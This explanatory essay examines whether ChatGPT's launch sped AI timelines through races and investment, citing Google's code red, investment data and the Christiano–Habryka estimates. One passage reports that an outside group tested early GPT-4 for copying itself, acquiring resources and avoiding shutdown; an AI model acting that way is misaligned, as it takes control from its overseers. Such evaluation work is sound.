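# Do impressive AI capabilities raise catastrophic risk by setting off races and investment?

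## How could an impressive AI capability raise catastrophic risk indirectly?

Some people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that displaying an impressive new ability can make a catastrophe more likely even if the ability itself harms nobody. In their view, investors, companies and governments see what AI can now do and want more of it, so more powerful systems arrive sooner and their builders take less care. Others argue that a striking display can reduce the risk by warning the public and lawmakers while they still have time to prepare. The dispute bears on decisions such as whether a company should release a chatbot, publish a test score or keep a finished system to itself.

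A salient capability is something an AI system can do that people outside the field notice and find impressive. A legible capability is one that outsiders can see, measure or check, whether or not it impresses them. A score on a standard programming test is legible, for example, but few people outside the industry will find it impressive. Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" more narrowly, for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population from which humanity could still recover, and calls anything beyond recovery "existential". The indirect argument concerns both kinds of harm.

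### From a demonstration to a catastrophe

The argument runs as a chain of cause and effect:

1. A demonstration changes what people believe about AI.
2. Those beliefs move money, talented people, new firms and governments.
3. The money and the newcomers bring powerful systems sooner, and competition weakens care.
4. With less time to prepare and less care in the building, a catastrophe becomes more likely.

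Beliefs about AI can lag well behind the technology, so a demonstration can change them abruptly. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until the start of 2021, explained the reaction to ChatGPT this way in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) and the discussion beneath it. Before OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, it had already offered language models (programs that generate text) to software developers, but few people had noticed how good the models had become. ChatGPT let anybody hold a conversation with one. On his account, much of the shock came from presenting an existing capability in a new way.

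Once beliefs shift, investors put money in, engineers change jobs, and companies that had stayed out start their own projects. When OpenAI studied how its next model, GPT-4, might affect international stability, it concluded that the model was most likely to do so by increasing demand for competing products in other countries. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model in March 2023, also lists conditions that could accelerate this effect, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and the know-how that scientists pass to one another. Some of the new money and people go to frontier developers, the organisations that train AI systems at or near the most capable level of the day, and some go to firms that want to join them.

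In AI research, "timelines" means how long the world has until AI systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe or transform society. Shorter timelines leave researchers less time to learn how to control such systems. Scott Alexander gave an example in early 2023 in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their date for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from about 2043 to 2031. Alexander thought they had probably over-reacted, but taken at face value, the change left researchers eight years instead of twenty.

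Investment can shorten timelines without making anyone less careful. The usual reason to expect less care is race dynamics, in which each competitor speeds up or spends less on safety because it fears losing to another. Two supermarkets in a small town may both prefer to close on Sundays, but each opens because the other might, and neither gains much. Grey and Segerie describe the same pattern among AI companies. One company cuts its safety testing to release earlier, its rivals cut theirs to keep up, and all end up in about the same relative positions with less testing than any of them wanted.

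In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe a real case in which pressure to impress made an AI system less safe. In early 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a person. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive system would make their vehicle look bad beside its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

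Drug companies also hurry to reach the market first, but Grey and Segerie observe that they seldom race to the bottom on safety, because regulators can refuse approval and injured patients can sue. In 2025, Grey and Segerie saw few such constraints on AI.

The fact that companies are racing does not show that racing is in their interest. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that developers may be hurrying towards something that would hurt the winner. She compares them to chess champions who play each other furiously in a place where all the prizes are for checkers. This possibility does little to weaken the indirect argument, because a developer that wrongly thinks it must win a race will still hurry.

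### Direct and indirect risk

Direct risk is the chance that a capability itself causes harm, either because someone misuses it or because the system goes wrong. An AI that could design a deadly new virus would carry a direct risk of catastrophe, but fluent conversation carries very little. A program that talks well can do real harm by misleading people who trust it too much or by helping scammers write better emails, but that harm falls far short of mass death.

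Tests of GPT-4 in 2023 gave some support to this view of early chatbots. OpenAI let an outside research group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether early versions could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The group found them ineffective at this. The finding was preliminary because the testers did not have the final version and could not give the model extra training for the task.

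The indirect worry about the same chatbots is that they "burn timeline", as Alexander put it. A chatbot that hurts nobody can still attract investment in its successors, one of which may be dangerous. One of Alexander's readers accepted this but objected to his comparison of OpenAI with an oil company. The reader wrote that an oil company's ordinary business does harm continuously, whereas OpenAI had used up time without yet putting everyone's life at risk.

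Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain why people can overlook indirect effects. Analysts usually sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, which directs attention to "the last step in a causal chain": the person who abused the tool or the machine that failed. The role of Europe's railways in the First World War fits neither category, since nobody misused the trains and they ran as intended. Their schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent account, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on the war and widen it.

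Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed calling such dangers structural, because they come from the situation that a technology creates. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, has since built a fuller classification on the idea. Grey and Segerie treat race dynamics as a "risk amplifier" rather than a separate danger beside misuse and failures of control. Racing makes those dangers worse because powerful tools reach bad actors before anyone has secured them, and developers have less time to find faults. The indirect argument therefore still depends on a direct risk, and a chatbot matters only if the systems that follow it can do catastrophic harm.

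### An old worry and OpenAI's name for it

Alexander recalls that in the early 2010s, people who feared advanced AI wanted above all to avoid an AI race. They hoped that DeepMind, the first big AI company, could go slowly, get everything right and avoid hype. He says the founding of OpenAI in 2015 wrecked that plan. Another of his readers doubted that this hope had ever been widely shared, and pointed out that the chip-maker Nvidia, the large technology companies and the universities had certainly not shared it.

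Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reports that her colleagues in AI safety widely accepted that one should not actively speed AI up, but mostly dismissed the idea of trying to slow it down.

In its charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the late stages of AI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing and help if a careful project that shared its values came close to success first. Section 2.12 of the *GPT-4 System Card* calls this worry "acceleration risk" and defines it as the risk that racing will bring "a decline in safety standards, the diffusion of bad norms, and accelerated AI timelines", all of which OpenAI believes make AI more dangerous to society. Bad norms spread when, for instance, one leading company releases a system with little testing and others come to treat that as normal. OpenAI gave acceleration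 risk as one reason it spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, and it asked forecasters how different ways of launching the model might affect the risk.

Because the definition starts from racing, it leaves out part of the chain. A company with no rivals could also use an impressive product to raise a great deal of money and develop dangerous systems sooner. The definition also covers only the harmful effects of publicity.

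### The opposing chain

The same demonstration can also lower risk. Seeing what AI can do alarms some people, which can lead voters to ask for rules, researchers to turn to safety, and lawmakers to start work on the subject. Society is then better prepared when dangerous systems arrive.

OpenAI relied on part of this reasoning in its 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI. "A gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one," the company wrote, because people and institutions can then adapt and put regulation in place. Alexander replied that a company that believed this would release one system, wait until society had adapted, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months.

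He also described a version that does not depend on any company's patience, the "fire alarm" argument. It holds that at some point an AI will do something frightening enough to produce a concerted response, and that this would be far better five years before the most dangerous systems exist than five months before. If faster progress now brings the alarm forward by more than the danger, the world gains time to respond.

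A few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, people already disagreed about how lawmakers would react. Oliver Habryka, commenting on Christiano's post, was most worried that the chatbot would shorten timelines and draw more companies into the field. He also expected regulation to be much harder with Microsoft and Google both committed to AI. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow, and expected a sudden run of unsettling products to make ordinary people more willing to support regulation.

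### Borrowed speed and events that were coming anyway

Some of the speed that a demonstration adds now may be offset by slower progress later, because it uses up an overhang, meaning progress that would be easy to make but that nobody has made yet. A large overhang can lead to sudden progress later. If the public goes on underestimating AI, Christiano expects slower progress now, then faster and more abrupt change once people realise their mistake. For the same reason, he would prefer the training of a world-transforming system to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since an industry that already spends heavily has less room to scale up suddenly.

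Clawback is the part of a speed-up that is later lost to slower progress because developers have already used up the easy gains. Christiano thinks clawback would cancel most of the benefit of holding back useful AI techniques. He adds that safety researchers do most of their effective work on systems close to the dangerous level, which would make a month gained late worth more than a month lost early. Alexander is sceptical of trading early months for late ones. The trade helps only if the lost time is regained later and companies then use it for safety rather than for lucrative products.

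Developers can also build up an overhang in private by withholding models, which means delaying, restricting or cancelling the release of a finished model. Withholding widens the internal-public gap, the difference between what a developer's unreleased systems can do and what the public has seen. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable systems, regardless of release decisions. A company can withhold without pacing and so keep developing more capable systems out of public view.

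The counterfactual effect of a demonstration is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Pressing a lift button that is already lit has no effect on when the lift comes. If the next person would have pressed it ten seconds later, pressing it now saves at most ten seconds. Christiano applied this reasoning to ChatGPT. He argued that the gap between what people believed about language models and what the models could do was going to close eventually, probably by the release of GPT-4. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

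Habryka thought events were less inevitable than that. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to training on people's ratings of a model's answers, and the only other leading developer he knew to have set up that method was Anthropic, whose staff overlapped heavily with OpenAI's. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche analogy fits Christiano's side better. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

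Whether a demonstration raises or lowers catastrophic risk on balance depends on how much sooner powerful systems arrive because of it, how much less carefully developers build them, how much better prepared the world is when they come, and how much of all this would have happened anyway. Suppose a launch in December starts a rush of investment that brings dangerous systems a year closer, but a rival would have started the same rush in April. The December launch then makes those systems arrive only about four months sooner than they otherwise would have. It also warns the public only about four months sooner, because the rival's launch would have caused the same alarm in April.

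## What did the launch of ChatGPT set off?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About three weeks later the press reported that Google's managers had declared an emergency, and by early February both Google and Microsoft had chatbots of their own. Private investment in AI companies took longer to rise. It fell in 2023, and the largest rise came in 2025.

### An existing model in a new form

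OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and asked the public to report its faults, offering prizes of up to $500 in credits. The chatbot was built on a language model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. OpenAI then tuned the model for conversation, starting with sample dialogues in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. Trainers also ranked alternative answers from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second program that scored answers. It then adjusted the chatbot to earn higher scores. OpenAI had already used this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, on InstructGPT, a model tuned to follow written instructions, and said it collected the data for ChatGPT slightly differently.

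ChatGPT was very similar to models that OpenAI was already selling to software developers. VentureBeat's launch-day report listed it beside davinci-003, a new GPT-3.5 model for developers that OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led the team working on making AI do what its users want, said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the models' scores on standard tests did not differ much.

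Schulman, one of ChatGPT's makers, found it easier to use and better at guessing what a person wanted, and his colleague Liam Fedus said the added conversational data had helped a great deal. The improvement hardly showed on the tests that specialists relied on, but anyone who typed a question could notice it. Because the launch drew attention to an ability while test scores barely changed, ChatGPT is an unusually clean case for studying the effect of publicity.

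The most likely reasons ChatGPT spread are that it was free, required no programming and allowed follow-up questions. OpenAI had not pitched its earlier language models to the general public. These reasons are inferences, since even the people who built the chatbot could not explain its popularity. "Like, honestly, we don't understand," Leike said about three months after the launch. Fedus pointed out that many earlier general-purpose chatbots had failed to catch on.

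Thompson's *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022) reports that GPT-3, the 2020 model from which GPT-3.5 descends, took two years to gain a million subscribed users. ChatGPT reached a million in five days, according to OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It reached about 100 million users in January 2023, which led some analysts to call it the fastest-growing internet service ever, as MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported. The 100 million is an outside estimate, but nobody disputes the general scale. Other companies' chatbots and image generators later added to the growth. The annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI puts adoption of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) at about 53% of the population within three years, faster than personal computers or the internet spread.

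### How Google, Microsoft and Meta responded

In December 2022, Grant and Metz of the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) summarised their story on 22 December. This is the best documented of the reactions because Grant and Metz had obtained an internal memo and an audio recording. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, held a series of meetings on AI strategy and reorganised the work of numerous groups to respond to the threat. Staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments were to help build and release new AI products until a conference expected in May. Because Trust and Safety staff were included, the reassignment is relevant to safety practice as well as to speed.

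Before the launch, Google already had its own chatbot, LaMDA, and its researchers had invented the main method behind ChatGPT. But Google had reasons to hesitate before releasing a chatbot to the public. More than 80% of its revenue came from advertising in 2021, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have little reason to click on an advertisement. Chatbots also made things up and could produce hate speech, which was a greater risk for Google, with its established reputation, than for a young company like OpenAI.

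After the code red, Google asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, and the pair reportedly met executives to discuss AI strategy (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*). On an earnings call on 2 February 2023, Pichai told investors that Google would release its latest AI to the public "very soon". On 6 February, Google launched a test version of its chatbot, Bard (Fortune, 2023). The Decoder, citing reports from Bloomberg and the New York Times, described an order to put generative AI into every major Google service with over a billion users within months, and a plan for more than 20 AI products that year. Later in 2023, Google merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which Business Insider (2024) lists among the company's moves since ChatGPT.

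Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's computers. By early February the two had agreed a new deal, which MIT Technology Review put at $10 billion, and Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into its Office software and its search engine, Bing. The new Bing ran on a next-generation OpenAI model that Microsoft had customised for search. Search was Google's main business, so Microsoft was now competing with Google where Google had the most to lose. By early March OpenAI also had an alliance with the consulting firm Bain, which planned to use OpenAI's models in marketing campaigns for clients including Coca-Cola.

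Meta's change of course took longer, and the evidence tying it to ChatGPT is thinner. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. In July, according to the release calendar in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), it released Llama 3.1 405B, which it called the first frontier-level open-source AI model. It later set up Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. By December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, dozens of leading researchers had left OpenAI either for that unit or for a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Meta was by then competing directly for the people who build frontier systems, but much else had happened in the three years since ChatGPT's launch.

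### Investment before and after

The longest consistent series on AI investment comes from the data company Quid, and Stanford HAI publishes it. "Private investment" means venture capital and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. "Corporate investment" adds mergers, minority stakes and share offerings. The table gives both in billions of US dollars, along with the amount of private investment that went to generative AI.

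| Year | Corporate AI investment | Private AI investment | Private investment in generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 360.7 | 145.4 | not given |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 113.0 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 104.3 | 25.2 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 151.5 | under 57 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 344.7 | 170.9 |

The figures in the generative column come from more than one edition of the index. The 2024 edition reported $25.2 billion for 2023, about eight times the figure for 2022. The 2026 edition reported $170.9 billion for 2025, up more than 200%, which puts 2024 below $57 billion. Quid's totals can change between editions as it finds more deals, so the column shows the direction and rough size of the change but not exact growth rates.

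Total private investment in AI fell in both 2022 and 2023, while investment in generative AI rose. The 2022 fall is little evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because ChatGPT launched only in December of that year. In 2023, private investors put about $22 billion more into generative AI than in 2022 and about $9 billion less into AI as a whole, so their spending on other kinds of AI dropped by roughly $30 billion. The excitement over chatbots that year mostly coincided with a shift of money within AI. A defender of the indirect argument can reply that the money moved towards the companies most likely to build dangerous systems, and that the total might have fallen further without ChatGPT. These data can't settle the second point, because they don't show what would have happened without ChatGPT.

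Private investment passed its 2021 level in 2024, but corporate investment didn't until 2025. The growth then became very concentrated. Stanford HAI counts 28 private deals of more than $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 the year before. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion. Companies working on AI infrastructure, models, research and governance attracted $143.2 billion, more than any other category, though the category is too broad to measure spending on frontier models alone. Nearly $286 billion of the year's private investment went to companies in the United States and $12.4 billion to companies in China. These figures understate China's effort because they exclude government funds, which by one estimate put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

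None of these totals includes what Google or Microsoft spends of its own money, so they miss much of the reaction to the code red. Capital spending, meaning money for long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips inside them, captures more of it. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The total is probably higher now, because Fortune reported in July 2026 that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported the same month that Alphabet, Google's parent, had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. These sums also pay for things that have little to do with frontier AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and some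 of the new data centres run models for customers rather than train them.

In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a joint venture that plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. Announced investments like this can far exceed the money already spent.

### What share prices can show

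Annual investment totals make it hard to isolate ChatGPT's effect, because much else happens in a year. Share prices change every trading day, so economists can look for a reaction in the days right after the launch.

In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang tested whether investors favoured companies whose employees did work that ChatGPT could speed up. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, judge 19,265 work tasks from O*NET, a database of American occupations. A task qualified if a ChatGPT-like tool could at least halve the time it took without lowering its quality. Some tasks qualified immediately, others would qualify only after someone built further software around the model, and physical tasks generally did not qualify. They combined the task scores into a score for each occupation, then used millions of public employee profiles, such as those on LinkedIn,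 to estimate how much of each listed company's work was exposed to the technology.

Eisfeldt and colleagues ranked the companies by exposure, divided them into fifths and tracked a hypothetical portfolio, "Artificial Minus Human", that bought shares in the most exposed fifth and bet against the least exposed. In the two weeks after the launch, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by more than 0.4 percentage points a day. The total gap kept widening for several weeks and exceeded 9% by the end of March 2023, which suggests that investors took time to work out what the technology meant. A March 2024 revision put the daily difference at 0.44%, and the paper's current summary gives a gain of 5% over the two weeks.

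A general rally in technology shares is unlikely to explain the portfolio's returns. The economists adjusted for movements in the whole market and also compared companies within the same industry, and the gap remained about as large. Finance lost value after the launch, yet its more exposed companies did much better than its less exposed ones. In real estate and rentals the more exposed companies did worse, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to displace them. Other news in the same two weeks could still have favoured companies with a lot of office workers.

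The result is weak evidence about research spending. The scores measured how much of a company's existing work a chatbot could take over or speed up, and Eisfeldt and colleagues found that the effect was distinct from whether the company sold AI products. IBM had the highest score among the largest American companies. A bank's shares could rise because it may need fewer analysts, even if the bank spends nothing on training larger models. On the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2024), two of the economists likewise explain the result as investors revaluing companies they expected to become more productive.

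Shares in several companies that supply or build AI rose after ChatGPT's launch. Some months later, UCLA Anderson Review noted that Nvidia, whose chips train most large models, had gained 150% and Meta 142%. Investors at first treated Alphabet as a likely loser, but its shares later rose too. A higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money or pay staff in shares, which can help a company spend more on research but doesn't oblige it to. The gains also had other causes, such as Meta's recovery from a long slump.

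Later model releases also moved share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports a similar test around 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, using data from January 2024 to April 2026. It ranks companies by how closely their shares had tracked the use of AI over the previous 13 weeks, and finds that high-ranked companies outperformed low-ranked ones in the days around a release. Investors were apparently still learning from new models long after ChatGPT's launch.

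### Would the money have come anyway?

The memo and the recording leave little doubt that ChatGPT changed what Google did in the winter of 2022–23. It is harder to know whether Google would have been doing anything different by, say, the end of 2023 without it. Pichai has since said, according to NDTV, that Google would "probably" have launched its own chatbot "a few months down the line". He explained that the chatbot still had many problems, and that people would not have accepted such a product from Google. If he is right, ChatGPT's launch brought Google's entry into the market forward by months.

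There are reasons to doubt him. He was speaking years later, as the head of a company that benefits from seeming to have been only slightly behind. Google would still have faced the conflict with search advertising, and it had already worked on chatbots for several years without making one its flagship product. In December 2022, many experts expected Google to keep improving its search engine gradually, which would have been much slower. Google had LaMDA and so could have competed sooner, but that doesn't show it had decided to.

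Microsoft had already supplied the computers for GPT-3.5, so it had good reason to invest more in OpenAI whether or not ChatGPT became popular. ChatGPT's popularity may have raised the price, sped up the agreement or encouraged Microsoft to challenge Google in search, but we can't tell which from the dates alone.

The later the spending, the weaker its link to ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. By the time companies drew up their 2026 budgets, they had seen several generations of better models and actual sales. Stanford HAI, using estimates collected by the research group Epoch AI, puts annualised revenue at about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic by early 2026. Demand from paying customers would be a reason to build data centres even if ChatGPT had never been a sensation, although ChatGPT helped attract many of those customers. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology,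 calls the release a "likely trigger" of an arms race among AI companies. That description fits the events of 2023 but would be too strong for the 2026 budgets.

By late 2025, AI companies were also reacting to releases other than ChatGPT. That December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" because Google's Gemini models were gaining ground. He told staff in a memo that OpenAI would release a model the following week that had beaten Gemini 3 in its internal tests. Fortune observed that OpenAI would find it hard to slow down, since it was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed its subscription income to keep growing. Google's alarm three years earlier, when it was the company trying to catch up, had also followed a rival's success with the public.

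## How much did ChatGPT shorten AI timelines?

In early 2023, Paul Christiano guessed that keeping ChatGPT off the market would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and Oliver Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Both guesses appear in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and neither man claimed much precision. No more rigorous estimate seems to have appeared since. Both wrote out their assumptions, so readers can change one and see how the estimate changes.

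### Turning ten billion dollars into weeks

From 2017, Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training models on people's ratings that was later used for ChatGPT. In his post, he defended that work against critics who said it had sped up the arrival of dangerous systems by making AI more profitable. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

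Habryka thought ChatGPT proved the charge. He estimated that the chatbot alone, by setting Google and Microsoft against each other and raising OpenAI's value, had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano called this unreasonable, so Habryka checked the figure against AI investment as a whole:

1. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. About $100 billion of that went to new companies, and firms such as Google and Microsoft spent the rest internally.
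2. About half the total could vary from year to year, which gives $100–250 billion.
3. About half of the variable part depended on how well products did, which gives $50–125 billion.
4. To account for $10 billion, ChatGPT had to explain between 8% and 20% of the product-driven part.

Habryka found that share plausible because ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product of recent years, and even 40% would not have seemed crazy to him. He started from the $10 billion and asked what it required, rather than deriving it. Each fraction in the calculation is a guess.

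His total is easier to check. Quid's figures, which leave out most of what companies spend internally, show about $104 billion of private investment and $201 billion of corporate investment for 2023, so the low end of his range looks reasonable. Another commenter thought the high end was inflated and guessed that the big technology companies could together use only about $50 billion that year. If the total were smaller, the same $10 billion would be a larger share of it.

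Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting. He said he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2–5%, which is what $10 billion adds to a total of $200–500 billion. He guessed that this would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. After allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he estimated one to four weeks.

Habryka thought the $10 billion would do more harm than ordinary AI money because much of it would go directly towards AGI, and he guessed that each dollar counted for three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than one would guess from the investment figures. Taking both into account, he estimated that ChatGPT had shortened timelines by eight to sixteen weeks, which he described as not enormously far from Christiano's answer.

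### Why the answers differ

The two men agreed on the money, so the gap comes from how much each dollar counts and from the small chance of a large effect on the race. A short calculation separates the two. Suppose AI spending grows by a fraction *g* each year and ChatGPT raises it permanently by a fraction *s*. Spending then reaches any given level earlier by

ln(1 + *s*) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

If progress follows spending exactly, timelines shorten by the same amount. That assumption favors the view that ChatGPT mattered, since progress also depends on ideas and trained people.

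The table uses two growth rates. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that capital spending by five large data-centre operators has grown 70% a year since March 2023. The slower rate, about 32% a year, is the average for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta between 2015 and 2020, calculated from totals published by the data-graphics site Voronoi.

| Weight of each ChatGPT dollar | Effective rise in spending | Weeks gained at 70% growth | Weeks gained at 32% growth |
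|---|---|---|---|
| Same as other AI money | 2–5% | 2–5 | 4–9 |
| Three times as much | 6–15% | 6–14 | 11–26 |
| Five times as much | 10–25% | 9–22 | 18–42 |

If each dollar counts as an ordinary dollar and spending is growing fast, the result is close to Christiano's estimate. Multiplying by three to five gives 6–22 weeks, which covers Habryka's whole range before he adds anything for the race. The most important assumption is therefore how much weight each dollar gets. The growth rate also matters a lot, because the same extra money shortens timelines by less when spending is already rising quickly.

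Habryka had long guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. Suppose 15% of ordinary AI money went into AGI research in 2023, compared with 80% of the money ChatGPT attracted. Each ChatGPT dollar would then speed up AGI about 3.5 times as much as an ordinary one. If only 40% of ChatGPT's money went into AGI research, the ratio would be about two. Google's response to ChatGPT included a lot of product work, such as adding generative AI to its existing services, so 80% looks high.

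Recent evidence somewhat supports a weight above one. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. If so, and if spending elsewhere had no effect on timelines, money that went entirely to frontier developers would count for more than twice the average. However, the estimate covers computing power in recent years, and Habryka needed the division of money in 2023.

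### Would investors have noticed anyway?

Christiano thought the effect was small mainly because GPT-4 would probably have shown people how good language models had become if nothing else had first. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work by then, so the model existed before ChatGPT became popular. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT brought that excitement forward by about fifteen weeks. Timelines would have shortened by that much only if all later progress depended on when investors got excited. Google and OpenAI could already afford to work at close to full speed during that time, so the effect was probably smaller.

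A sensational product could start a rush of investment limited only by how fast money and people can move, in which case an earlier start brings everything forward. Or investors could respond to how good AI visibly is at each moment, in which case it hardly matters when ChatGPT appeared once GPT-4 is out. Revenue probably follows both patterns, since companies need time to find customers and a model good enough to sell. GPT-4 might have impressed fewer people if OpenAI had offered it only to software developers.

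People credit the AI boom to OpenAI's existence, the unexpected success of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), Google's decisions about scaling, Microsoft's willingness to invest and several other things. Christiano also complained that if each of these had as large an effect as people claim, together they would explain far more than all the variation in AI investment.

The complaint is sound, but it rules out less than it seems to. As Christiano himself pointed out in Habryka's defence, the variances of independent causes add up, rather than the sizes of their effects. If AI investment typically differs from its expected level by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Ten causes could not each move it by $100 billion. ChatGPT could therefore have had a $10 billion effect even if many other causes had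 effects of the same size.

Habryka doubted that anyone else was about to do what OpenAI did. He said that no rival had produced anything similar in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually closer to two and a half years, which helps his case. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built a good chatbot whether or not others had worked on RLHF first. This did not persuade Habryka, who thought that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued strongly that RLHF would speed up commercial AI.

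They also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed. Christiano thought that training on good sample dialogues would have worked nearly as well. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for aggressive replies in February 2023, Habryka took it as evidence against this view, relying on an outside guess that Microsoft had tuned the chatbot without RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training data, and pointed out that Google's LaMDA and an earlier OpenAI model had avoided some of Bing's faults without RLHF. The episode does not show how long it would have taken to build a good chatbot without RLHF.

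Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading that it had reached 100 million monthly users. That figure may be too high. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, preferred a report in which two people with knowledge of the numbers put the figure at more than 30 million. The same report said OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly so that other companies would not upstage it. OpenAI evidently thought a rival product was close. If it was right, its launch had little counterfactual effect, but its fear is only weak evidence of what rivals would have done.

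Other guesses from the online debates of 2023 vary widely, partly because they estimate different things. One participant thought Google and others were about six months from releasing chatbots of their own. Another guessed that ChatGPT-like abilities would have arrived three to seven years later if OpenAI had never bet on scaling up GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and on RLHF. The second guess covers the effect of years of OpenAI's research decisions, so it is little help in estimating the effect of the launch in November 2022, when the model already existed.

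Christiano and Habryka disagree partly because of temperament. Christiano said he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while Habryka sees events as more contingent and random. The documented reaction inside Google supports Habryka's view for the winter of 2022–23. Christiano's position is stronger for the years that followed, because GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT.

### How much of the time comes back

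Later in 2023, Christiano estimated clawback, the part of a speed-up that slower progress later cancels out. He was writing about language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step. Companies were spending billions on the models and far less on agents. If agents turned out to be important, a small investment could later produce a sudden improvement, unless earlier work had already used up the easy gains.

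He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later on, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day is worth twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study dangerous behaviour directly. If both guesses are right, the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now.

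Let *f* be the fraction of a day returned and *v* the value of a later day compared with a day now. The early speed-up helps if *f* × *v* is above 1, breaks even at 1, and hurts below 1. The table gives the result in days at their present value.

| Fraction returned (*f*) | Relative value of a later day (*v*) | *f* × *v* | Net result of gaining one day now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | loss of 1 |
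| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | loss of 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | break even |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | gain of 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | loss of 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | gain of 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 2 | −1 | loss of 2 |

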